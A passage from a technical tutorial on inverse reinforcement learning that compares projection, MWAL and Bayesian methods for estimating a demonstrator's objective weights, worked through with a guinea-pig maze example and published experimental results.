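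Abbeel and Ng also give a version that replaces step 3 with a search for the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. This version compares whole policies, whereas Ng and Russell's margin rule compares single actions. It needs a quadratic-programming solver. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, both versions approached the demonstrator's totals at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster.

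### A guarantee about value

Once the totals match to within $\epsilon$, the learner's score is close to the demonstrator's under the true weights $\mathbf{w}^*$, whatever they are:

$$|\mathbf{w}^* \cdot \bar{\mathbf{V}} - \mathbf{w}^* \cdot \mathbf{V}^E| \;\le\; \|\mathbf{w}^*\|\,\|\bar{\mathbf{V}} - \mathbf{V}^E\| \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The first step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the assumption that the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1. The bound holds for every such weight vector, so the algorithm doesn't need to find the demonstrator's true weights.

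Abbeel and Ng prove that, with $d$ objectives whose amounts at each step lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm stops after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. If the analyst has to estimate the totals from recorded trajectories, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ given

$$m \ge \frac{2d}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

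of them. Take a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total on an objective. With two objectives and 95% confidence, the second formula requires about 1,750 demonstrations, and with 15 objectives about 19,000. The explicit form of the first bound, for exactly known totals, gives about 1,060 rounds and 11,000 rounds respectively.

In practice the algorithm needed far less data. On the large grid, where each of 64 blocks of squares was a separate objective, the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance with only a few trajectories. It needed even fewer when the researchers told it which blocks had any reward. An analyst with a short, correct list of objectives has the same advantage.

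The fourth animal, which insists on 0.7 hay and so goes to location 4, shows that matching totals can reveal little about weights. A mixture that visits location 1 on 40% of runs, location 2 on 10% and location 3 on 50% has the same average meal, (0.7, 0.4), without visiting location 4. The algorithm moves towards this mixture, but the weights it proposes do not settle. Starting from location 2, it proposes hay weights of 0.5, 0.83, 0.52 and 0.79 in the rounds after the first, while the distance to the animal's totals falls from 0.07 to under 0.05.

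Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues show in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* that the projection algorithm is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for minimizing a convex function over a convex set. The function here is half the squared distance to the demonstrator's totals, and the set is the convex hull of returns. The proposed weight vector is the negative gradient of this function. It gives the direction in which the mixture should move next, which need not stay the same from one round to the next.

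The direction is also very sensitive to measurement error near the end of the search, because it is the difference between two nearly equal vectors. Suppose the experimenter records the meal at location 3 as (0.6, 0.58), with slightly too little carrot. Starting from location 2, the second round still produces equal weights and finds location 3, leaving a gap of about 0.013. The algorithm stops there if the tolerance is 0.02, but if it is 0.01, the algorithm continues and the next weights are roughly (0.010, −0.008), which again describe an animal that dislikes carrots. An analyst who wants weights should therefore not set the tolerance below the error in the totals.

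Abbeel and Ng looked at the weights in their driving experiment. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each recording. The weight on collisions was −0.08 when the driver's priority was avoiding them and +0.23 when he was trying to hit as many cars as possible. These values are sensible, as they point out, but nobody had specified true weights to compare them with. A person also chose the final policy, and therefore its weights, by inspecting the candidates.

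Some of the weights are meaningful only relative to each other. Five of the features record which lane or roadside strip the car is in, and exactly one of them is active at any moment, so adding the same amount to all five weights changes no decision. For the driver who stayed in the middle lane, the weights were 0.81 for that lane and −0.51 for the right lane. Adding 0.51 to all five would make the apparent dislike of the right lane look like indifference, without changing how the car drives.

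### A game between policies and weights

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the projection guarantee keeps the learner's performance close to the demonstrator's, so a learner that matches a poor demonstrator's totals also performs poorly. They instead assume that the analyst has recorded every objective so that more is better. The weights are then non-negative and sum to 1.

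They set the problem up as a zero-sum game. One player picks a policy, possibly a mixture, and the other picks weights. The policy player gains the amount by which its policy outscores the demonstrator under those weights, and the weights player loses the same amount. The value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\min_{\mathbf{w}}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{V}^{\psi} - \mathbf{V}^E),$$

where $\psi$ ranges over all mixtures of policies.

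A standard linear programme could solve the game, but it would need a column for every deterministic policy, which is far too many even on a small grid. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning (MWAL), avoids listing them. It starts with equal weights. In each of $T$ rounds, it finds the best policy for the current weights, computes that policy's return vector $\mathbf{V}$, and updates each objective's weight:

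$$W_i \leftarrow W_i\,\beta^{G_i}, \qquad G_i = \frac{(1-\gamma)(V_i - V_i^E)+2}{4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln d / T}}.$$

It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The formula for $G_i$ converts the difference in totals to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is less than 1. An objective on which the current policy scores higher than the demonstrator therefore loses weight relative to one on which it scores lower. At the end, the algorithm returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

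With high probability, this mixture scores at least $v^* - \epsilon$ more than the demonstrator under the true weights, provided that

$$T \ge \frac{9\ln d}{2(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon'$ is a third of what remains of $\epsilon$ after subtracting the errors from approximate solutions, truncated trajectories and imperfect objectives. The number of rounds grows with $\ln d$ rather than $d \ln d$. Going from two objectives to 15 multiplies this bound by about four and the explicit projection bound by about ten. MWAL may not need fewer demonstrations, however, because Syed and Schapire believe their tighter sample-size analysis also applies to projection.

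Their driving simulator shows the effect of assuming that more is better. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times a second. The projection algorithm matched both its speed and its collision rate, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Projection copied this too, at 2.23 collisions a second, while MWAL drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

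The second case shows a problem for inferring weights. The bad driver may have been achieving exactly what it wanted, but the game excludes the weight that a preference for collisions requires, so the driver can only be modelled as an incompetent one with ordinary preferences.

### Equilibrium weights minimize regret

The game also has an answer for the weights. Von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to change places without changing the value:

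$$v^* = \min_{\mathbf{w}}\max_{\psi}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{V}^{\psi}-\mathbf{V}^E) = \min_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\psi}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\psi} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^E\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the best achievable score under $\mathbf{w}$ minus the demonstrator's score, which is the demonstrator's regret. The weights player minimises the policy's score relative to the demonstrator's, so the equilibrium weights are the ones that make this regret as small as possible, and $v^*$ is the regret that remains. It cannot be negative, because no demonstrator can score higher than the best policy. Zahavy and colleagues call the search for weights "inverse reinforcement learning" and the search for a policy "apprenticeship learning".

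For a visitor to location 3, regret at hay weight $h$ is

$$\max(h,\; 1-h,\; 0.6,\; 0.4+0.3h) - 0.6.$$

This is zero for every $h$ from 0.4 to 0.6, so each of these weights is an equilibrium and $v^* = 0$. Whenever the demonstrator is optimal for some allowed weights, the equilibrium weights are exactly its weight region. MWAL starts at 0.5, immediately finds location 3, and stays at 0.5 because the totals match. It would also stay at 0.5 for an animal with a true hay weight of 0.42.

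A visitor to location 4 scores $0.4 + 0.3h$. Its regret is $0.2 - 0.3h$ when $h$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, where location 3 is best, and $0.7h - 0.4$ when $h$ is above 0.6, where location 1 is best. Below 0.4, where location 2 is best, regret is higher than anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret is lowest at $h = 0.6$, so the equilibrium weights are (0.6, 0.4) and $v^* = 0.02$. Minimizing total slack gave the same answer for this animal.

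In equilibrium, the policy player visits location 1 on 30% of runs and location 3 on 70%. The average meal is then (0.72, 0.42), which is 0.02 higher than (0.7, 0.4) on both foods, and therefore 0.02 higher under any weights that sum to 1.

MWAL's updates reach these proportions automatically. Starting from equal weights, MWAL chooses location 3, which has 0.1 less hay and 0.2 more carrot than the animal's meal, so the hay weight rises. Once the hay weight passes 0.6, the best response becomes location 1, which has 0.3 more hay and 0.4 less carrot than the animal's meal, so the hay weight falls again. On a logarithmic scale, each visit to location 1 lowers the ratio of hay weight to carrot weight by 0.7 units, and each visit to location 3 raises it by 0.3. These changes balance when MWAL chooses location 1 in three rounds out of ten.

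| Observed animal | Hay weights that make it optimal | Last weights from projection, starting at location 2 | Weights from MWAL, starting equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to location 1 | 0.6 to 1 | (1, −1) | just past (0.6, 0.4) |
| Goes to location 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Goes to location 4 | none | do not settle | hover around (0.6, 0.4) |

For the visitor to location 1, MWAL stops adjusting the weights once they enter the correct region, so it reports the most balanced tastes that fit the behaviour. Chester, who likes only hay, would appear fairly fond of carrots. The margin rules make the opposite error and report tastes that are too one-sided.

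MWAL returns a policy, so anyone who wants weights has to choose how to extract them. Averaging the weight vectors from all the rounds is safer than using the final one. The regret of an average of weight vectors is never more than the average of their regrets, which in MWAL comes within the algorithm's error of $v^*$. This guarantee doesn't extend to the vector from any single round.

The analyst also needs to know the sign of each objective, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. Syed and Schapire suggest that an analyst who is unsure should list both the objective and its negative. The game's value is then always zero and the algorithm copies the demonstrator. This is acceptable for an apprentice but useless for inferring weights, because equal weights on hay and minus hay cancel out, and likewise for carrot. The reward is then zero everywhere, so every guinea pig has zero regret.

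### Using the algorithms to estimate weights

Ikenaga and Arai (2024), in *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate objective weights from a sequence of past decisions instead of questioning the decision-maker. They start with a set of Pareto-optimal policies, which no alternative can improve on in one objective without losing in another, and use the estimated weights to rank them. They found the method effective on a standard multi-objective reinforcement learning benchmark.

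They had introduced the approach in a two-page conference paper in 2018. Lu and colleagues write that the method trains an agent on candidate weights, compares its totals with the demonstrator's, and accepts the weights once the totals converge. They also write that it updates its candidates randomly, which would make it much cruder than Abbeel and Ng's method. But in their own account of the experiments, they call it the projection method and say that it starts from a random preference. Most likely, only the starting point is random, since the projection algorithm uses the gap in the totals to determine every later candidate.

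In 2022 Takayama and Arai replaced projection with MWAL and used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the policy, to solve for each candidate set of weights. This extended the approach to continuous states, which can't be listed in a table. On a benchmark with continuous states, their method estimated weights better than both projection and Bayesian optimization, a general technique for searching with few trials.

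Lu and colleagues give the most detailed figures, having re-implemented both methods as baselines for their own method. The demonstrators were trained agents, so their weights were known. In one task, an agent crosses a grid to reach one of ten treasures and trades travel time against treasure value. Each treasure is the best choice for a known range of weights, and an estimate counts as correct if it falls inside that range. For optimal demonstrations, projection was correct for eight treasures and MWAL for nine.

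This score is less informative than it looks because some treasures are optimal over a much wider range of weights than others. The last treasure is optimal for any treasure weight from 0.51 to 1, so when a demonstrator chose it, Projection's estimate of 0.98 and MWAL's estimate of 0.67 both count as correct. The fourth treasure is optimal only from 0.10 to 0.11. Projection estimated 0.16 for a demonstrator that chose it, and this small error is enough to make an agent choose the sixth treasure instead.

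Results were much worse with more objectives. In a traffic task, an agent collects two items while weighing time, items, traffic rules, collisions and bumping into walls. For the most cautious of four driving styles, the projection method estimated the weight on collisions as 0.00, when the true weight was 0.44. MWAL put at least 0.99 of the weight on time for all four styles, although the true weight on time was never above 0.12.

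A likely cause of the MWAL failure is the scale of the updates. Lu and colleagues' version of the rule uses the raw difference in totals as the exponent, without first rescaling it to between 0 and 1. Each time step carries a penalty of 1, so an agent that takes ten more steps than the demonstrator has a difference of 10 on time, while a missed item adds a difference of only 1. With five objectives and 100 rounds, the extra steps would multiply the time weight by about 5.2 in a single round, and the missed item would multiply its weight by about 1.2. The agent might be slow only because it has not finished training. The result is therefore weak evidence against MWAL in its original form.

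### The cost of retraining

In environments much larger than the maze, finding the best response to a weight vector means training an agent. Lu and colleagues point out that the projection method trains a new agent from scratch for every candidate, and that both methods repeat the whole search for each new demonstrator. The analyst must also run each trained agent many times to estimate its totals. Zahavy and colleagues used 300 simulated runs for each estimate in a small grid and 1,000 in a driving task.

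In theory, MWAL needs fewer rounds when there are many objectives, which would save time, but the gain was small in Lu and colleagues' tests. Going by their timings, MWAL took about 20% less time than projection on the treasure task, 2% less on a task with six objectives, and slightly more on the traffic task. They gave the algorithms similar time budgets, which may have hidden some of the difference.

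Zahavy and colleagues reduce the number of rounds with a variant of Frank–Wolfe that can take "away steps". The ordinary projection algorithm can only add policies to the mixture, so an unhelpful policy from an early round loses its share slowly as others join. An away step directly reduces that policy's share and can remove it. The number of rounds then grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ rather than $1/\epsilon^2$, so each tenfold gain in accuracy adds a fixed number of rounds instead of multiplying the total by 100. That number depends on the geometry of the convex hull of returns and can be large. In both test environments, the variant approached the demonstrator's totals faster than the original.

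Away steps speed up the matching of totals, and they do nothing to make the proposed weights a better estimate. If weights are the goal, it may be better to make each round cheaper. An analyst who already has the collection of policies that are optimal for some weighting can look up the best response to any candidate. With a modest collection, the loop is unnecessary, because the minimum-regret weights come from a small linear programme:

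$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,z}\; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{V}^{j}-\mathbf{V}^E)\le z \ \text{ for every policy } j \text{ in the collection},$$

with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The collection depends only on the environment, so the same one serves for every demonstrator. When it would be too large to compute, a weight-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes the weights as an input, can stand in for it. The analyst trains this policy once and can then test a new candidate by changing the input, although any weights for which the policy performs poorly will make the demonstrator's regret look smaller than it is.

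## Bayesian estimates for a demonstrator who sometimes errs

Minimizing regret gives an estimate of the weights even when the demonstrator errs, but Bayesian inference also measures how plausible other weights are. The analyst starts with a prior probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each observed choice, using a model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes. The result is the posterior distribution. Because the model allows for mistakes, a single one lowers the probability of the true weights without ruling them out.

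### The Boltzmann choice model

The usual model of mistakes extends the noisy-choice rule for the maze to decisions with later consequences:

$$P(a \mid s, \mathbf{w}, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta\, Q^*_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, Q^*_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q^*_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a)$ is the action value that value iteration computes for the weights $\mathbf{w}$. The demonstrator is less likely to make mistakes that lose more value. If one action has a value 0.1 higher than another, the demonstrator is 2.7 times as likely to choose the first when $\beta$ is 10, and 1.2 times as likely when $\beta$ is 2.

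The model is slightly inconsistent, because the values assume that a demonstrator who errs now will never err again. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses "soft" values that allow for later errors. The next section covers other methods, which assign probabilities to whole trajectories. All of these approaches agree in the maze because it has only one choice.

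It is hard to judge whether a $\beta$ of 10 is reasonable without working out what it implies. It means an average shortfall of 0.044 per run for Louis, who likes both foods equally, but 0.021 for Chester, who likes only hay. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest putting the prior on how close to optimal the policy is, which they consider more natural to specify.

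### From a prior to a posterior

The Dirichlet distribution is a convenient prior for weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Its density is proportional to $\prod_i w_i^{c_i-1}$. Setting every $c_i$ to 1 makes all weight vectors equally likely. Larger values favour demonstrators who weight the objectives more evenly, and values below 1 favour those who care about only a few.

Even the uniform prior depends on the units. If the experimenter records hay in half-portions and again treats all weights as equally likely, the prior probability that location 1 is best rises from 40% to 57%. An analyst with little data should check whether the conclusions still hold after such a change.

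Given observed state–action pairs $D$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(\mathbf{w} \mid D, \beta) \;\propto\; p(\mathbf{w}) \prod_{(s,a)\in D} P(a \mid s, \mathbf{w}, \beta).$$

The transition probabilities don't appear, because they are the same for every weight vector and cancel.

Suppose an unfamiliar guinea pig runs once to location 3. If $\beta$ is 10, an animal with a hay weight of 0.5 does this on 43% of runs and one with a hay weight of 0.9 on 4.3%, so the visit favours 0.5 by about 10 to 1. If $\beta$ is 2, the probabilities are 28% and 23%, and the visit favours 0.5 by only 1.2 to 1. Ten visits in a row raise the odds to about nine billion to 1 when $\beta$ is 10 and 8 to 1 when $\beta$ is 2.

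The assumed noise therefore determines how wide the posterior is. Starting from a uniform prior, the central 90% of the probability covers these hay weights:

| Observed | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| One visit to location 3 | 0.05 to 0.94 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Ten visits to location 3 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.39 to 0.57 |

The same ten runs can look like weak evidence or strong evidence, depending on a number that the analyst chose before seeing them.

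### Sampling with PolicyWalk

With two objectives, the analyst can compute the posterior at a thousand points and be done. With more objectives, or a separate unknown reward for every state, the points become too numerous. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw samples instead, using an algorithm called PolicyWalk. They wrote it for a reward per state. For weights over known objectives, it works like this:

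1. Lay a grid over the possible weights. Start at any point and find the optimal policy $\pi$ there.
2. Pick a neighbouring point at random.
3. Compute the value of every action under the new weights, assuming that the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards.
4. If some action now beats the one $\pi$ recommends, $\pi$ is no longer optimal. Improve it with a few steps of policy iteration, starting from the old policy.
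5. Move to the new point with probability $\min(1, p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$, the ratio of the two posterior densities. Otherwise stay.
6. Record the current point and return to step 2.

In the long run, the walk spends time at each point in proportion to its posterior probability. If the demonstrator has visited location 3 once and $\beta$ is 10, the walk always accepts a move from a hay weight of 0.6 to 0.5 and accepts the reverse move 79% of the time.

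The denominator of the choice rule depends on the weights, but Ramachandran and Amir absorb it into a constant and leave it out of the ratio. In the maze, this would discard all the information in a visit to location 3, which scores 0.6 for every hay weight. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call this choice of likelihood probably the weakest point of the approach. Later Bayesian methods generally keep the denominator.

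Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with $N$ states and a uniform prior, the walk comes within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps. The proof uses the version without the denominator and requires rewards no larger than about $1/N$. They regard this limit as harmless because rescaling rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, but shrinking the rewards with $\beta$ fixed makes the assumed demonstrator noisier, which changes the posterior being sampled.

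Their tests used random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One was a learning agent stopped before it had finished training, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method, and led to better policies. Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule, which makes this a fairer test than many later ones.

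### The cost of each proposal

The likelihood depends on the optimal values under the proposed weights, so each step of the walk can require solving a new decision problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on small grids, PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds per effectively independent sample with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36, and 246 seconds with 144.

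Their own method, ValueWalk, proposes action values and computes the rewards from them, which takes a single pass through the Bellman equation. It took 0.77 seconds on the largest grid. The shortcut doesn't carry over directly to known objectives, because an arbitrary set of action values implies a reward for each state and action that usually isn't a weighted sum of hay and carrot.

Known objectives allow a different shortcut. Convex hull value iteration, from Barrett and Narayanan, stores the value vectors that are best for some weighting, and the optimal value for any proposal is then

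$$Q^*_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \max_{\mathbf{q}\in\mathcal{Q}(s,a)} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q}.$$

With 50 observed decisions, four actions and six stored vectors for each, evaluating a proposal takes 1,200 small multiplications and no planning.

When the sets are too large to store, a neural network that takes the weights as an input can estimate the values, but the likelihood multiplies the network's errors by $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 10, an error of 0.05 in one action's value changes the odds of a choice by a factor of 1.6. If the error recurs in the same direction over ten choices, the combined factor exceeds 100.

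### Estimating the noise along with the weights

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat the problem as preference elicitation, the decision-theory task of finding out what someone wants and by how much. Their model has a prior over reward functions and, for each one, a prior over the policies the demonstrator might follow. If the policies obey the Boltzmann rule, the second prior reduces to a distribution over $\beta$. The algorithm draws a reward function and a $\beta$ from their priors, solves for the resulting policy, and accepts or rejects the pair based on how well that policy predicts the observed actions. The output is a joint posterior over reward functions and $\beta$.

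They tested this on random decision processes and on random mazes in which a chosen move succeeded with probability 0.7. The demonstrators followed the Boltzmann rule at various noise levels. For each demonstration, the sampler drew 10,000 pairs and discarded the first 2,000. Averaged over 100 environments per setting, the policy computed from the inferred rewards scored higher than the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own preferences, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Syed and Schapire's MWAL stayed close to the demonstrator but never beat it, while PolicyWalk and Ng and Russell's method generally did worse. The results favour the joint method partly because the demonstrators made the kind of mistake it assumes. The experiments measured the quality of the policies, not the accuracy of the inferred preferences.

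Choices depend only on the product $\beta\mathbf{w}$, so $\beta$ and $\mathbf{w}$ cannot be estimated jointly unless the analyst fixes the scale of the weights (*Blind Inverse Game Theory*, 2025). *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that requiring non-negative weights to sum to 1 removes this ambiguity. The data determine the products $\beta w_i$, which sum to $\beta$, and dividing each product by $\beta$ gives the weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating $\beta$ requires a known reward for calibration, but the constraint on the weights removes that need.

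This works only if the available options differ in enough ways. If the experimenter closes locations 3 and 4, the odds of choosing hay over carrot are $e^{\beta(2h-1)}$, where $h$ is the hay weight. A careful animal with $h = 0.6$ and $\beta = 10$ then has the same odds as a more error-prone one that values only hay, with $h = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. With all four locations open, the visit frequencies distinguish the two animals. If 100 runs end at the four locations 16, 16, 42 and 26 times respectively, the equal visits to hay and carrot imply a hay weight of 0.5. Location 3 then scores 0.1 more than either, and its 42 visits against 16 imply a $\beta$ of about 10.

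For the fourth animal, which always goes to location 4, the best joint fit is a hay weight of 0.57 and a $\beta$ of about 9. Under this fit, the animal is rather careless and picks location 4 on 28% of runs, so ten straight visits would have a probability of about three in a million. An analyst who checks the fitted model against the data would notice that random error alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

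The prior on $\beta$ also matters. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use a gamma distribution that puts 95% of its probability below 3. Their action values add up rewards over many steps, so even a small $\beta$ can produce purposeful behaviour. But in the guinea-pig maze, where no score exceeds 1, Louis with a $\beta$ of 3 would choose location 3 on only 30% of runs. Anyone who borrows a prior on $\beta$ should therefore compare the scales of the rewards first.

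Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026, *TRAIL-IRL*) fit several reward functions and several noise levels at once to unlabelled trajectories, by maximum likelihood rather than by estimating a posterior. In their simulations, this recovered the rewards better than a model with a single shared noise level, in which differences in noise can appear as differences in preferences. They applied the method to 140 migration records from 79 white storks, and a standard model-selection criterion favoured four reward functions and three noise levels. Birds with noisier movements tended to be further ahead on the route, which fits earlier findings that leading birds search for rising air and others follow. Some of the modelled noise may therefore be useful exploration.

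Noise can also differ between objectives. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality value, because demonstrators may overlook some. Someone who forgets a feature acts much like someone who doesn't care about it. The method therefore directs the person's attention to the neglected features, collects more demonstrations, and fits them with the same weights but different rationality values.

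### When the assumed noise is wrong

Many studies fix $\beta$ in advance. If the value is too high, the analyst mistakes random choices for evidence of preference. For example, a guinea pig with a hay weight of 0.9 and a $\beta$ of 2 might go to the four locations 42, 8, 23 and 27 times in 100 runs. An analyst who assumes the correct $\beta$ estimates the weight at about 0.9, with a standard error of 0.08. An analyst who assumes a $\beta$ of 10 would expect an animal with that weight to choose the hay on 87% of runs, and so attributes the shortfall to a liking for carrot. The estimate falls to 0.62, which is 0.28 too low, yet its standard error is only 0.02.

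Raising the assumed $\beta$ further moves the estimate towards 0.6, the weight that minimizes total regret. The logarithm of each choice's probability is

$$-\beta \times \text{regret} \;-\; \log \sum_k e^{\beta(\text{score}_k - \text{best score})},$$

and with four options the last term always lies between 0 and $\log 4$. For large $\beta$ the regret dominates, and the Bayesian estimate approaches the one from the slack method.

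Setting $\beta$ too low exaggerates preferences instead. Suppose that the animal's hay weight is 0.7, its $\beta$ is 10, and it goes to the hay on 56 of 100 runs. If $\beta$ were 2, even an animal that cared only for hay would go there on 47% of runs. An analyst who assumes that $\beta$ is 2 will therefore estimate a hay weight of 1, the highest possible value.

Ghosal and colleagues find that overestimating $\beta$ does more damage than underestimating it, and they advise erring on the low side. In grid worlds with linear rewards, they compared a default $\beta$ of 1 with a value fitted to calibration data, in which the demonstrator acts on a reward the analyst already knows. With four calibration rewards and five responses to each, the fitted value performed nearly as well as the true $\beta$. The gain was largest for very noisy demonstrators. They also tested the approach with people,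 who can follow an assigned goal. Artificial agents can be trained on known weights, but calibration is harder with an animal such as a guinea pig, which can't easily be assigned a goal.

Their advice suits small samples better than large ones. They inferred each reward from only five responses, and with so little data a low $\beta$ cautiously keeps the posterior close to the prior. With 100 runs, the estimate is no longer cautious but is still biased. If an assistant used the two wrong estimates above to choose between pure hay, (1, 0), and a mixed dish, (0.8, 0.8), it would give the mixed dish to the first animal and the hay to the second, and each would lose 0.1.

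Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that, for a perfect demonstrator, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever $\beta$ the analyst assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, and the maze is a counterexample to the claim. An animal that never errs and has a hay weight of 0.65 always goes to location 1, but for any positive $\beta$, a hay weight of 1 makes those visits more probable than a weight of 0.65 does.

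The same effect happens to help with Chester's 99 trips to the hay and one to the carrot. Minimizing regret gave a hay weight of 0.6, whereas a $\beta$ of 10 gives a posterior mean of about 0.98, close to his true weight of 1. The posterior mean is this high because the analyst has assumed that an animal with a weaker preference for hay would have gone to the carrot more often.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming a demonstrator's errors follow the Boltzmann rule damages inference far more than the irrational behaviour itself does.

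### Which weights to report

Most users want less than a full posterior, so the analyst often has to reduce it to one weight vector. After a single visit to location 1 with $\beta$ at 10, the most probable hay weight (the mode) is 1 and the mean is 0.79. Ramachandran and Amir point out that the mean has the smallest expected squared error. They prefer it because a posterior can have several peaks, and the highest may represent the rest badly. They also show that, when the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method amounts to reporting the mode under a prior that favours rewards near zero. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes attackers by weights on known features, also reports the mode.

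If the purpose is to act for the demonstrator, the natural criterion is expected regret. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that minimises it is the optimal one for the mean reward, as with the centroid of a weight region. For example, suppose someone feeding the animal must choose between pure hay and a mixed dish of (0.85, 0.85). Hay is the better choice at the mode, but its expected score is 0.79 against 0.85 for the mixed dish, so acting on the mode loses 0.06 on average.

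Expected regret doesn't single out one weight vector, because all weights that lead to the same choice have the same expected regret. In the original maze, every hay weight above 0.6 is as good as the mean. An analyst who wants to describe the animal's tastes should therefore report the mean with an interval around it.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) minimize the worst loss over all rewards consistent with the evidence, which requires no prior. If the analyst knows only that the hay weight is between 0.6 and 1, the animal's loss could be as high as 0.25 with pure hay and 0.15 with the mixed dish. This rule also selects the mixed dish, but in general its choice can be determined by an improbable weight vector.

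A 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, checked this on 100 random grids with an unknown reward in each state and five short demonstrations at a $\beta$ of 2. The intervals from ValueWalk's samples contained the true reward 88.8% of the time. The figure was 90.1% for a faster approximation introduced in the paper, but only 52.1% for an older one. The methods were given the correct $\beta$, so these figures show how well the calculations work, not how reliable the intervals would be for human demonstrators.

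### When repeating the observation stops helping

More runs keep narrowing the posterior when the demonstrator is noisy and $\beta$ is known. For Louis with a $\beta$ of 10, a hundred runs give a standard error of about 0.02, because his visits to the other locations show how close in value he finds them.

The choices of a nearly perfect demonstrator provide much less information about its weights. If $\beta$ is 500, an animal with a hay weight of 0.55 chooses somewhere other than location 3 about once in 40 million runs, and one with a weight of 0.5 does so even less often. A million visits to location 3 would change the odds between these weights by only 2.5%. Ghosal and colleagues show that as $\beta$ tends to infinity, the posterior becomes the prior restricted to the weights that make the choice optimal. With a uniform prior in the maze, the posterior is flat between 0.4 and 0.6, however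 often the animal repeats the choice.

An analyst who wrongly assumes a $\beta$ of 10 for this animal would not notice the problem, because the posterior would keep narrowing around 0.48 with every visit, wherever the true weight lies within the region.

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, show how much the environment limits what a sampler can recover. They pooled 20 trajectories from two simulated types, one attracted to red objects and the other to blue, on a grid with 16 known features. With $\beta$ fixed at 5, their method sorted every trajectory correctly. But when all weight vectors were scaled to length 1, the estimates were on average 1.355 away from the true weights, and two orthogonal vectors would be 1.414 apart. That error is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the relevant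 weights as accurately recovered. One likely cause of the error is that the default grid contained no blue objects, so the trajectories of the type attracted to blue could show only that it avoided red.

The experimenter can solve this by observing different choices. If the experimenter closes locations 3 and 4, a single run by the nearly perfect animal shows whether its hay weight is above or below 0.5, which a million runs in the original maze could not show. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) combines evidence from several maze layouts in this way, using a uniform prior and a $\beta$ of 10.

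*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the layouts automatically from a pool of 100 random mazes. After 20 trajectories, its estimates led to policies as good as those from 100 trajectories collected by cycling through the mazes. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could still reach.

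## Maximum-entropy estimates

Very different mixtures of policies can match a demonstrator's total for each objective. To choose among them, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum-entropy principle from statistics, which selects the probability distribution that agrees with the evidence and makes the fewest further assumptions. This gives a noisy-choice model of whole trajectories, with one fitted weight per objective.

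### The least committed distribution

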